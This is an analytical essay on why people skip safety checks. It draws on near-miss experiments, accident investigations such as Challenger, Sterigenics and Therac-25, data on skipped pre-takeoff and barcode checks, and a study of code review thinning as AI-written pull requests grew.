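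Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed. Supervisors who judge this way have no reason to correct a bypass that happened to cause no harm, and colleagues who see it go uncorrected may conclude that it is allowed.

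Further experiments tested what people do after a near miss. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on failures, but gave only one group an additional paragraph describing near misses. Across the experiments, people with near-miss information felt safer and chose the riskier option more often. Reading about a near miss can have this effect even on people who did not experience it. An engineer who has never skipped review might become more willing to do so after hearing that a colleague skipped it without consequences. This is one of the few results that could help explain why an engineer bypasses a gate for the first time.

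Feeling safer after hearing that others came through unharmed can be reasonable. The Bayesian in the earlier example also lowered her estimate after a clean run, though only slightly. But Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation, and concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If they are right, a manager cannot discover the problem by asking for estimates, because an engineer may give a sensible figure for the chance of an outage and still behave as if one could not happen.

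In scenarios about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm, Tinsley and colleagues found that people underestimated later dangers and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. The effect can reverse when people see it as a disaster that almost happened. The night engineer's team could log "no customer records affected" or "we would have lost the records if the database had been running". Both are true, but the second is more likely to make the next engineer wait for a reviewer.

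Outside the laboratory, a narrow escape does not always make people careless. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, that approached the American coast in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. When Fran threatened, researchers looked for but did not find a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the last one came to nothing. People who evacuate before a storm turns away took a precaution that proved unnecessary, so their experience is more like detaching the radio panel than like a lucky bypass. They did not give up the precaution as quickly as the Israeli drivers, perhaps because they had taken it only once and because their lives were at stake.

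Researchers are more confident that near misses can mislead people than they are about why. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, argues from four studies that people focus on the details of the case and neglect how often such cases end badly, especially when they are thinking concretely. This explanation draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things. But when many laboratories jointly tested the theory in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, they found limited support for it, and one measured effect was only 0.006 standard deviations, which is practically zero. This weakens Kirshner's explanation but doesn't show that the near-miss effect is false. The effect has appeared in several scenarios, although much of the evidence comes from Dillon, Tinsley and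 their collaborators.

All these experiments present the near miss to participants, whereas engineers have to notice it and then decide whether to tell anyone. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes business professor Peter Madsen's analysis of two decades of anomalies on unmanned NASA flights. Staff were more likely to report near misses when the agency emphasised safety over other goals, and less likely when its safety climate was poor. An organisation with a poor safety climate may therefore receive the fewest warnings even though it needs them most, which an experiment on individuals reading a scenario cannot show.

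### Copying in groups

Most of the participants in these studies decided alone, so their choices reveal little about how a shortcut spreads. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, studied groups instead. With the pandemic in mind, they predicted that people who rarely see harm would become complacent, and would also copy one another's reckless behaviour, making the problem worse. In two experiments, a total of 312 people played a repeated game, and the results supported both predictions. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the data.

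This is more direct evidence on how rule-breaking spreads than the near-miss studies offer. But a game has no second engineer whose job is to say no, and its players don't have to work together the following week. Among engineers, a disapproving colleague might slow the spread by stopping the first imitator. The spread could also be faster, because a newcomer who copies a senior engineer without knowing the rule has no chance to decide against breaking it.

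A realistic test would use many teams with the same approval rule, have one member of some teams openly bypass it, and count how many colleagues did the same over several months. Few companies would agree to that on a live system. Researchers could run the test on a simulated system, but the participants would know that no customers depended on it.

### Misconduct that grows in small steps

None of the experiments above tests the moving baseline in Vaughan's account of NASA, where engineers judged each new sign of damage against the previous one. A test has to vary the size of the steps from one case to the next. Two well-known studies of dishonesty did this, but they are weaker evidence than the work on rare events.

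In 2009 Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published experiments in which participants acted as auditors and accepted or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. They reported that the auditors accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation had grown gradually than when it appeared all at once. If this finding is right, a reviewer who would refuse to release software with fifteen failing tests might agree to it after approving earlier releases with one, then three, then eight.

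Journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over concerns about manipulated data, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. Those problems do not show that the 2009 result is wrong, but a company should not base its reviews on it unless independent researchers have reproduced it.

David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied the person who cheats rather than the person who approves. Participants could cheat for rewards that either grew over several rounds or became large suddenly, and the researchers reported more cheating when the rewards grew gradually. The experiment is relevant to escalation, as when an engineer starts by skipping review on one-line fixes and ends up changing the customer database alone.

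Even if both results are sound, they apply only partly to engineering teams. People who inflate an estimate or claim a reward they have not earned know they are being dishonest, and they do it for money. The night engineer wanted to restore a service, and Vaughan's NASA engineers thought they were following the rules. Gradual steps may affect honest people less, because they have no guilt to explain away, or more, because an engineer who has recorded a reason for every step has less cause to look back at where she began.

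## Accident investigations in safety-critical engineering

Volunteers in the experiments lost a few points or cents when a gamble went badly, but the people in the next five cases were responsible for a space shuttle, three plants that handled dangerous chemicals, and a machine that treated cancer with radiation. Official investigators interviewed staff and reviewed company documents for their reports on the shuttle and the plants. The fullest account of the radiation machine is a study by two computer scientists.

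### Challenger, 1986

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the shuttle's booster rockets and could place a "launch constraint" on an unsolved problem. Under its rules, the constraint stood until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how one such gate worked. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first of its two O-rings had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches and damaged the backup ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, put a constraint on the next flight and all later ones.

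Mulloy also had the authority to waive the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row. He and a colleague testified that the waiver covered Challenger's last flight too. He understood a constraint to require his staff to present the latest damage at the flight readiness review and show that it was still within their experience. So he was following official procedure, which is Vaughan's point about Challenger.

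Mulloy was entitled to grant the six waivers, but the people above him had no record of them. NASA required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. The Rogers Commission also found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing document for the readiness reviews. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Jesse Moore, who headed the review panel, did not know about them.

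He had a reason to think the next flight would be safe. Technicians tested each joint before launch by pumping in air, and they had tested the damaged joint at 100 pounds per square inch. Putty in the joint could hold back air at that pressure and hide a ring that was not sealing. Marshall therefore raised the pressure to 200, enough to blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. But the air left holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the ring. Nozzle rings had shown damage on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50, on 56% at 100, and on 88% at 200. Witnesses from NASA and from Thiokol, which made the boosters, said they had known the test could contribute to the erosion.

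A clerical error then kept the constraint from coming up as open at Challenger's review. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although nobody had solved them. Thiokol's Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had refused the request, but on 23 January the tracking staff marked the problem closed.

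Challenger took off five days later with its joints at 31 degrees Fahrenheit, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier launch. A field joint, which connects two sections of the rocket casing, failed in the right booster, and all seven people aboard died. Mulloy's constraint concerned a different joint, the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that once the erosion predictions had proved wrong for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted those for the field joint too.

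The commission recommended a new joint design and a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA. It also asked for a policy on who may impose and remove launch constraints.

### Sterigenics, 2004

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic and highly explosive gas. A computer filled a sealed steel chamber with the gas, pumped much of it out, and flushed the chamber several times with nitrogen or air. An operator then opened the door a few inches, and a duct carried the last traces of gas to a pollution-control device with an open flame. The flushing was the main protection against an explosion. Except in an emergency stop, changing the sequence required a manager's password.

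On 19 August 2004, two technicians were looking for a fault in an empty chamber. They ran a test cycle with 125 pounds of gas, found nothing wrong, and wanted to put the chamber back into production. They asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the flushing. He agreed and gave one of them the password, which the technician typed in. The report mentions no earlier case of anyone doing this.

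All three men believed that flushing was only for drawing gas out of the products, and this chamber held none. But the first pumping removes only 55% to 60% of the gas. Of the ten employees the U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew this. A trainer had explained it in 1997, before the supervisor joined the company, and senior staff assumed the supervisor knew enough to decide alone. No instrument measured the gas in that chamber, although the company had suitable monitors on some of its other sterilisers.

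About 50 pounds of gas remained. When the technician opened the door, the gas reached the flame, and the fire travelled back along the duct and blew up the chamber. The explosion threw one of the chamber's doors, which weighed about two tons, some 75 feet. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers, but by luck none were there.

Hazard studies had missed the danger. In 1993 a team considered what would happen if a door opened with gas inside, and wrote "no effect" because the computer would prevent it. But the computer would prevent it only as long as nobody used the password. In 1997 an operator at a sister plant opened the wrong chamber and caused an explosion. The company decided the same could not happen at Ontario, where the chambers were automated.

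In HSE's terms, the supervisor made a mistake, because he skipped the step deliberately but did not understand what it was for. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore recommended training everyone who held a password, with emphasis on flushing empty chambers. It also recommended safeguards that would not depend on what the staff believed, such as continuous gas monitors connected to alarms or interlocks.

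### Formosa Plastics, 2004

At Formosa's plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, operators made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in reactors. After each batch, an operator washed out the reactor and drained the water through a valve at the bottom. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) describes an interlock that kept this valve shut whenever the reactor's pressure exceeded 10 pounds per square inch.

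The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had also given operators a way to bypass the interlock. If a reactor overheated, they might need to release its contents into an empty one, which the interlock would prevent. So Borden fitted the air hoses with quick connectors, which let an operator attach an emergency hose and force the valve open. A supervisor had to authorise this but did not have to be there, and the hose left no sign that anyone had used it.

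On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. He apparently went downstairs to drain it but walked to D310 instead, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was partway through a batch. Its valve would not open, and investigators later found the emergency hose connected. The operator died, so the board inferred this sequence from the equipment and survivors' accounts. The shift supervisor said nobody had asked him for permission.

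If the operator thought he was under a reactor full of water, the valve must have looked broken when it would not open. Operators on the lower level did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to check. Until 2002 he could have asked a group leader, an experienced worker assigned to his area. Formosa abolished those posts when it bought the plant and left one shift supervisor in charge of everything.

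About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. Five workers died, including two who had stayed to try to control the release, and three suffered serious injuries.

About two months earlier, in February, an operator had also used the hose without authorisation and mistakenly emptied a working reactor into a tank, and vinyl chloride escaped through a vent. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and they were still discussing it when the plant blew up.

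The U.S. Chemical Safety Board identified Formosa's reliance on a written procedure as a root cause of the accident. It concluded that managers should have treated a better interlock as urgent, and made recommendations to the company, regulators and industry bodies.

Stronger locks do not guard against mistakes if the person who approves opening them cannot see the equipment. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator held the key to one, and the control-room operator held the key to the other. In 2005, the control-room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, as the rules required. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

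### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the pesticide methomyl and heated the residue in a tank to break it down. An interlock kept the residue out until the tank held clean solvent at a minimum safe temperature, so that the methomyl in the residue would break down as it arrived, before much could build up.

In August 2008, staff restarted a Bayer CropScience unit after a long shutdown and deliberately overrode an interlock. *CSB report on Bayer CropScience* (2011), a blog's copy of an official press release, calls the override a principal cause of the accident. One override does not show whether staff routinely started the unit this way.

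Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* adds that the company was under pressure to resume production and restarted too early. A new computer control system made matters worse. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, nobody had properly set up its control board, the operators lacked training, and the company had not reviewed and approved the operating procedures before the restart. Staff may have seen the interlock as another thing that did not work yet, but that is a guess.

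The residue went into a runaway reaction, which generates heat faster than the equipment can remove it. The tank burst, killing two workers and injuring eight other people. A system for detecting methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, was also out of service during the restart, but the plant's emergency staff assumed it was working. Rasmussen had warned about unseen gaps like this in layered defences.

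In *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer revise its procedures to cover every way of running a unit, including start-up. The board also wanted the state to create a regulator to oversee chemical plants.

### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 study of the accidents draws largely on lawsuits and regulators' correspondence.

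The machine stopped in one of two ways when its software detected a fault. For faults treated as serious, the operator had to restart the machine completely. For the others, it paused, and she could continue by pressing the P key, for "proceed"; the software forced a restart only after five pauses in one treatment. Many faults appeared on the screen only as the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain.

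Operators saw these messages often. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. One operator involved in an accident testified that she had stopped paying much attention to malfunctions because most had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine paused a few seconds into a treatment, and its screen showed no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine paused again. This repeated until the fifth pause, when the machine forced a restart. The patient had received a severe overdose. In Tyler, Texas, the following March, the screen of another Therac-25 showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock, and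 when the operator pressed P, he felt a second shock. He died five months later.

A software flaw, not the P key, caused the first overdose in Tyler. The operator triggered it by quickly correcting a typing error in the treatment settings. Pressing P then exposed the patient to the same fault again. This was not strictly a bypass, because the manufacturer had provided the key for this purpose. The operators resemble a colleague who approves a change without reading it, although they had very little information to review.

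The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in 1986 and required a plan to correct it. Under the final plan, operators had to fully restart the machine and re-enter all the settings after any interruption related to the dose. The manufacturer also had to add a shutdown circuit independent of the software. Leveson and Turner criticised the earlier practice of fixing one suspected fault after each accident and then assuming the machine was safe.

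### Habit, single acts and design

| Case | Way past the gate | Earlier occasions on record | Habit or single act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Waiver by the manager who had set the constraint | Six flights in a row | Habit |
| Sterigenics | Password passed on by a supervisor | None | Single act |
| Formosa Plastics | Emergency air hose | One, two months earlier | Single act with a precedent |
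| Bayer CropScience | Interlock overridden during start-up | Unclear | Unclear |
| Therac-25 | One key | Fault messages many times a day | Habit |

Theories of drift, in which standards decline gradually, fit the shuttle best, and would also fit Bayer if staff had made a habit of overriding the interlock. They explain much less about Sterigenics, where a single conversation led to the bypass. A manager there who watched for a gradual decline would have seen none before the explosion.

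The Therac-25's design encouraged bypassing most clearly, because continuing took one keystroke and investigating a fault meant interrupting the treatment. The hose at Formosa had a legitimate emergency use, but nothing limited it to emergencies. The password at Sterigenics was harder to obtain, but after the supervisor said it aloud, anyone who heard it could use it. At Marshall the weakness was organisational, because the manager responsible for having the boosters ready could also lift the constraint on them.

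In the Sterigenics, Formosa and Therac-25 accidents, the people who bypassed the safety gates wrongly believed, respectively, that the chamber held no dangerous gas, that the reactor held water, and that the patient had received little or no radiation. None of the gates provided information that would have corrected them. At Formosa, the valve stayed shut, as a jammed valve would, and the operator would have had to go upstairs to check the pressure. A pressure gauge beside the valve might have prevented the accident even with the hose still in place.

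These cases also show why a stricter rule is often a weak remedy. Formosa already required a supervisor's permission, and its retraining after February repeated that requirement. Investigators could not determine whether the operator on duty in April had attended, so the training may have failed or he may not have received it. Either way, someone who thinks he is draining water has little reason to remember a rule about emergencies. A bypass permit, which is written permission to disable an interlock for a limited time, might have helped more at Bayer, where staff knew they were overriding one.

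### Cases chosen by their outcome

Investigators go where harm has occurred. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated Sterigenics because the explosion was serious and could have killed people. Two days after the Illiopolis accident, the board's *CSB Chairman Merritt Declares Full Root-Cause Investigation of Fatal Accident* (2004) called it one of the most serious in the board's history. The February release at the same plant involved the same hose and missing permission, but the public knows about it mainly because the April explosion brought investigators there. If operators had also used the hose on other nights without spilling anything, there would be no record of it.

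Accident reports therefore cannot show how often a bypass ends well, or even whether bypassing makes an accident more likely. Suppose investigators study ten explosions during plant start-ups and find that staff had bypassed an interlock in eight of them. Whether bypassing raised the risk depends on how often staff also did it in start-ups without an explosion, which the reports do not cover. If there were 10,000 such start-ups and staff had bypassed an interlock in 8,000 of them, the risk of an explosion would be about 1 in 1,000 with or without a bypass. If they had done so in only 500, the risk would be about 1 in 64 with a bypass and 1 in 4,750 without one.

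Engineers can work out from chemistry and physics that opening a pressurised reactor releases its contents, without counting uneventful start-ups. The missing counts matter more when the danger is uncertain, as it was with the O-rings, or when a company has to decide which of its many gates deserve attention first.

Anyone who learns about bypasses from accident reports alone sees only the cases where something went wrong. NASA managers made a similar error the night before Challenger's last launch. When they discussed the cold, they compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern became plain when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the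 four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

Investigators can sometimes recover part of the missing comparison. After a Gulfstream jet crashed in 2014, they could check the recorded data from the same crew's earlier take-offs. Chemical plants with computer controls could keep similar records of every override, but an override made with a hose or a spoken password leaves no record.

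## How often checks are skipped in cockpits, hospitals and code repositories

Flight recorders run on every flight, so after the Gulfstream crash of 2014, investigators could count how often the same pilots had skipped the same check on earlier flights without coming to harm. Barcode scanners in hospitals and code repositories in software companies leave similar records, and some researchers have accompanied pilots and nurses to observe what the records don't capture. The reported rates of skipped checks range from 2% to 98%, partly because the studies count different things.

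### The Gulfstream at Bedford

A gust lock holds a parked jet's elevator, ailerons and rudder still so that the wind can't damage them. Pilots release it when they start the engines, then move the controls through their full range to check that it is off. On 31 May 2014, the crew of a Gulfstream G-IV at Bedford, Massachusetts, skipped both steps. When the captain tried to lift the nose at take-off speed, the controls would not move. The jet ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, and all seven people aboard died.

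The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the official American investigation, reports that the two pilots had not made a complete flight-control check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks they did make. Over 176 take-offs, ending with the crash, they made two complete checks and 16 partial ones, such as moving the elevator and ailerons but not the rudder. Twelve of these 18 checks, including both complete ones, came in the first 47 take-offs. The pilots checked something before about one in four of those take-offs, and before about one in 20 of the later ones. Accident investigations rarely show a decline in checking this directly. The first two checks on the list were already partial, so the habit of skipping full checks probably began before the record did.

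Both pilots died, so investigators had to infer their intent. Because the pilots had omitted checks consistently, the NTSB concluded that the omissions were deliberate, but it could not tell whether the pilots consciously skipped the check on the last flight. A pilot who stopped making a check long ago may no longer decide each time to skip it.

Skipping the check contributed to the crash because moving the controls would have revealed that the lock was on. On the earlier take-offs the omission did no harm because the lock was off. The check matters only when somebody has forgotten to release the lock, and nobody can work out from one crew's record how often that happens.

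Other safeguards failed too. An interlock should have kept the throttles almost closed while the lock was on, but tests on nine other G-IVs found that the throttles could move three to four times as far as intended. Gulfstream had demonstrated the design to regulators with engineering drawings, and nobody had tested whether it worked. Under the operator's manual, pilots could be dismissed for ignoring procedures, but the chief pilot responsible for enforcing them was in this crew. Outside auditors had passed the company in 2012 without watching a flight.

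The NTSB thought large airlines have some natural protection against the habit of skipping checks. Their pilots often fly with colleagues they have just met, and can work together only if both follow the standard procedure. Two pilots who nearly always fly together can gradually depart from the procedure in the same way, with nobody else in the cockpit to find it odd. A software team in which the same two engineers always approve each other's changes has the same weakness.

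### Three years of business flights

Investigators had no figures on how often other business aviation crews skipped the flight-control check, so they asked the industry's trade association, the NBAA, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Analysts used recorded data to see whether the crew had moved each control surface fully in both directions, allowing for the accuracy of the sensors.

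Crews made only a partial check before 15.62% of flights and no valid check before 2.03%, so they failed to comply on nearly 18% of flights. The Bedford crew was an extreme case, but skipping all or part of the check was common.

The average does not show how the omissions were spread among crews. The rate of flights without a check would be about 2% if the crews of eight of the 379 aircraft never did one, or if every crew forgot once in 50 flights. Someone would need to confront a few crews in the first case, while every crew would need a better reminder in the second. Recorder data also cannot show whether a crew forgot a check or refused to do it, although a long series of omissions by one crew would strongly suggest refusal.

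Checks are probably skipped more often across the industry than in this sample. Only about 1% of business operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those that volunteer for one may be more careful than the rest.

NBAA also looked at whether news of the Bedford crash, which killed seven people, changed behaviour. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after it. But some of the decline came before the accident, as the share had been as high as 6.29% in January 2013. By December 2015 it was back up to 2.03%. The total rate of incomplete and missing checks hardly changed, at 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months afterwards. The crash and the detailed official report on it had little lasting effect on whether crews moved the controls properly before take-off.

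The study did not compare what happened on flights with and without a full check, so it gives no estimate of the added risk.

### Observers in the cockpit

Recorders capture what pilots do with the controls but little of what they say, such as whether they read a checklist aloud. Airlines can learn more from a Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, in which a trained observer sits behind the pilots on ordinary flights. Crews take part voluntarily, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

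Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reported that observers saw at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of the more than 20,000 flights they had monitored at over 70 airlines since 1996. The most common were minor, such as leaving out a spoken altitude call or running a checklist from memory. In one more serious case, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to keep to 160 knots on approach. The captain told his first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft could settle into a stable approach earlier, and did not inform the controllers.

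Crews who departed from procedure on purpose also made more mistakes by accident.

| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

These figures fit James Reason's point that violations and errors are dangerous together. A plausible mechanism is that a crew running a checklist from memory can miss a forgotten switch that reading the list would have caught. But fatigue or carelessness could also cause both violations and errors, without one leading to the other. Harder flights are a less likely explanation, because the number of outside difficulties, such as storms or awkward instructions from controllers, was about the same in all three groups. However, that count does not measure how serious each difficulty was.

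The way observers judge intent may explain part of the pattern. James Klinect, who runs the organisation that collects the data, admitted that observers "can't get in the guy's head". Sometimes pilots announce that they are going to break a rule. In other cases the observer infers intent from repetition, so if a crew misses the same call four or five times, the observer records one deliberate departure. Crews that often forget things are more likely to forget the same thing repeatedly, and so to be classed as deliberate. Researchers could check this by counting only the departures that pilots had openly discussed.

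Crews presumably behave better when observed, so 49% may be too low for ordinary flights. But a flight includes many procedures, so the figure is compatible with crews who follow nearly every rule. If crews had 50 chances per flight to depart from the rules, and did so independently 1.3% of the time, about half of all flights would contain at least one departure.

The audits also include a rare count of what happens after one kind of bypass. Most airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is too fast, too steep or off course in the last stage. Observers saw unstable approaches on 4% of flights, or about 800 times. Crews abandoned the landing in 3% of these cases. They landed uneventfully in 87%, and in the remaining 10% they touched down too early, too late or well off the centreline.

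A crew that continues an unstable approach therefore has about a nine in ten chance of learning that doing so was fine. Most of the rest end as near misses, and Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that many pilots will treat those as successes. Without the same figures for stable approaches, however, nobody can say how much of the 10% resulted from the decision to continue.

Klinect told his audience that airlines often hand the results to departments already busy with the latest crisis, where figures about uneventful flights create no urgency.

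### Barcode scanners in hospitals

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on a drug before giving the drug. The computer compares both with the prescription and shows an alert if they don't match. A nurse can bypass this gate by overriding the alert, not scanning, or scanning something else in place of the wristband.

Ross Koppel and colleagues published the best-known study of these workarounds in 2008. They analysed computer logs of nearly 308,000 drug administrations at five hospitals and found that nurses had overridden alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of drugs, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*. AHRQ PSNet's *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (2011) reports that they also watched nurses, interviewed staff and joined one hospital's own analysis of how its system could fail.

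The extra work revealed bypasses that the log could not show. Nurses had stuck copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, computer carts and their belt rings. When a nurse scans the copy on the doorjamb, the log shows a correct match between patient and drug, even if the nurse is treating a different patient. Some nurses scanned drugs for several patients in advance and carried them round on one cart. A hospital that reads only the override log will miss these bypasses, as it would miss the shared passwords that Banja described at the newborn unit.

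The log can also make nurses look worse than they are. Koppel's team found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, many of which left the nurse little choice. Barcodes were smudged, torn or hidden under another label. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries ran out, and the wireless connection failed. A nurse who overrides an alert because the scanner can't read a crumpled label may have checked the drug properly by eye. In Reason's terms, many of these workarounds are situational violations, like those of the shunters who had to stand between moving wagons.

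The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that many hospital systems can record a nurse's stated reason for an override along with the override itself. That would help distinguish overrides caused by torn labels from those caused by impatience, as long as nurses choose the true reason rather than just picking the first one listed.

Observers find much higher rates than logs do. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) covers 5,793 drug administrations by 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew that pharmacy students were watching them, but not exactly what the students were recording. The students compared what they saw with each ward's written procedure and found at least one workaround in 62.7% of administrations. Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, were the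 largest group, at 36% of all workarounds. Another 28% involved identifying the patient, typically because the patient had no wristband to scan.

This also happened outside the Netherlands. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which observers followed 44 nurses on two wards and saw departures from barcode policy in more than half of their observations. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses using electronic medication records, found that workarounds fell into recognisable patterns, though they looked varied at first. For example, nurses memorised a patient's drugs, or worked from a printout and left the computer in the corridor. The patterns suggest that nurses learn many workarounds from each other or arrive at them under the same conditions.

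In the Dutch data, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. The difference in the share of administrations involving a workaround is less dramatic. If that share were 50% on the better-staffed shifts, an odds ratio of 5.6 would raise it to about 85%. Workarounds were also more common in the evening than in the morning. Nurses with more than two years' experience were no more likely to use them than newer nurses, which counts against the idea that long practice makes people careless.

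Staffing is still only a suspected cause. The hospitals averaged from four to seven patients per nurse, but they also used different scanning software. van der Veen and colleagues allowed for differences between wards and between nurses, but with only four hospitals they could not fully separate the effect of a heavy workload from that of awkward software.

### From workarounds to drug errors

An earlier analysis of the same Dutch observations linked workarounds to drug errors, which could harm patients. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

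This is a correlation, and the types of error make it doubtful that the workarounds simply caused the errors. Of the errors, 78% were omissions, in which the patient did not get a prescribed drug. Only 8% involved a drug that nobody had ordered, and 6% a wrong dose. A scanner compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the prescription, so it should be best at catching the wrong drug or dose. How scanning would have prevented most of the omissions is less clear. A rushed shift could have caused both the omissions and the workarounds.

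*Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2008) cites studies in which barcode systems reduced drug errors by 65% to 86%. Skipping scans should therefore let some errors through, but these averages don't show how many, because nurses choose which scans to skip. They may skip mostly with familiar patients and drugs, where the scan would rarely have caught anything, or in emergencies, where a mistake is more likely.

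The advisory also describes reported errors that followed workarounds and overridden alerts in hospitals with barcode systems. These reports show that workarounds and overrides can lead to harm, but like accident reports, they don't include the workarounds that caused none.

### Code that no colleague reads

A software company's code repository records who reviewed each change and when, so researchers can count reviews without watching people work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can comment on and approve before its author merges it into the shared code.

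In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
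|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the total number of changes a month roughly tripled. The number of unreviewed changes a month therefore grew about ninefold.

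A smaller share of the reviews that people still did included comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Simpler changes are unlikely to explain this, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading of a change that needs no correction, but many may resemble the approval without reading described earlier. The repository doesn't record how long anyone spent reading, so its data can't confirm this.

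The figures also don't show how many engineers broke a rule. Late in the study, the company itself began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so engineers weren't bypassing a check when those changes merged without human review. Because He and colleagues count missing human reviews whether or not the rules required them, 32% is an upper limit on the share of changes that engineers merged in breach of a rule about human review.

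Engineers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Review declined across the company's work as a whole, which fits a shortage of reviewers better than misplaced trust in AI.

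Waiting times also point to a shortage. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human review with comments took at least 63 hours or so from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times for all changes eventually fell, but only because more of them skipped that review.

### Reverts and later fixes

The researchers looked for signs that thinner review had let more bad code through, and found no sudden collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

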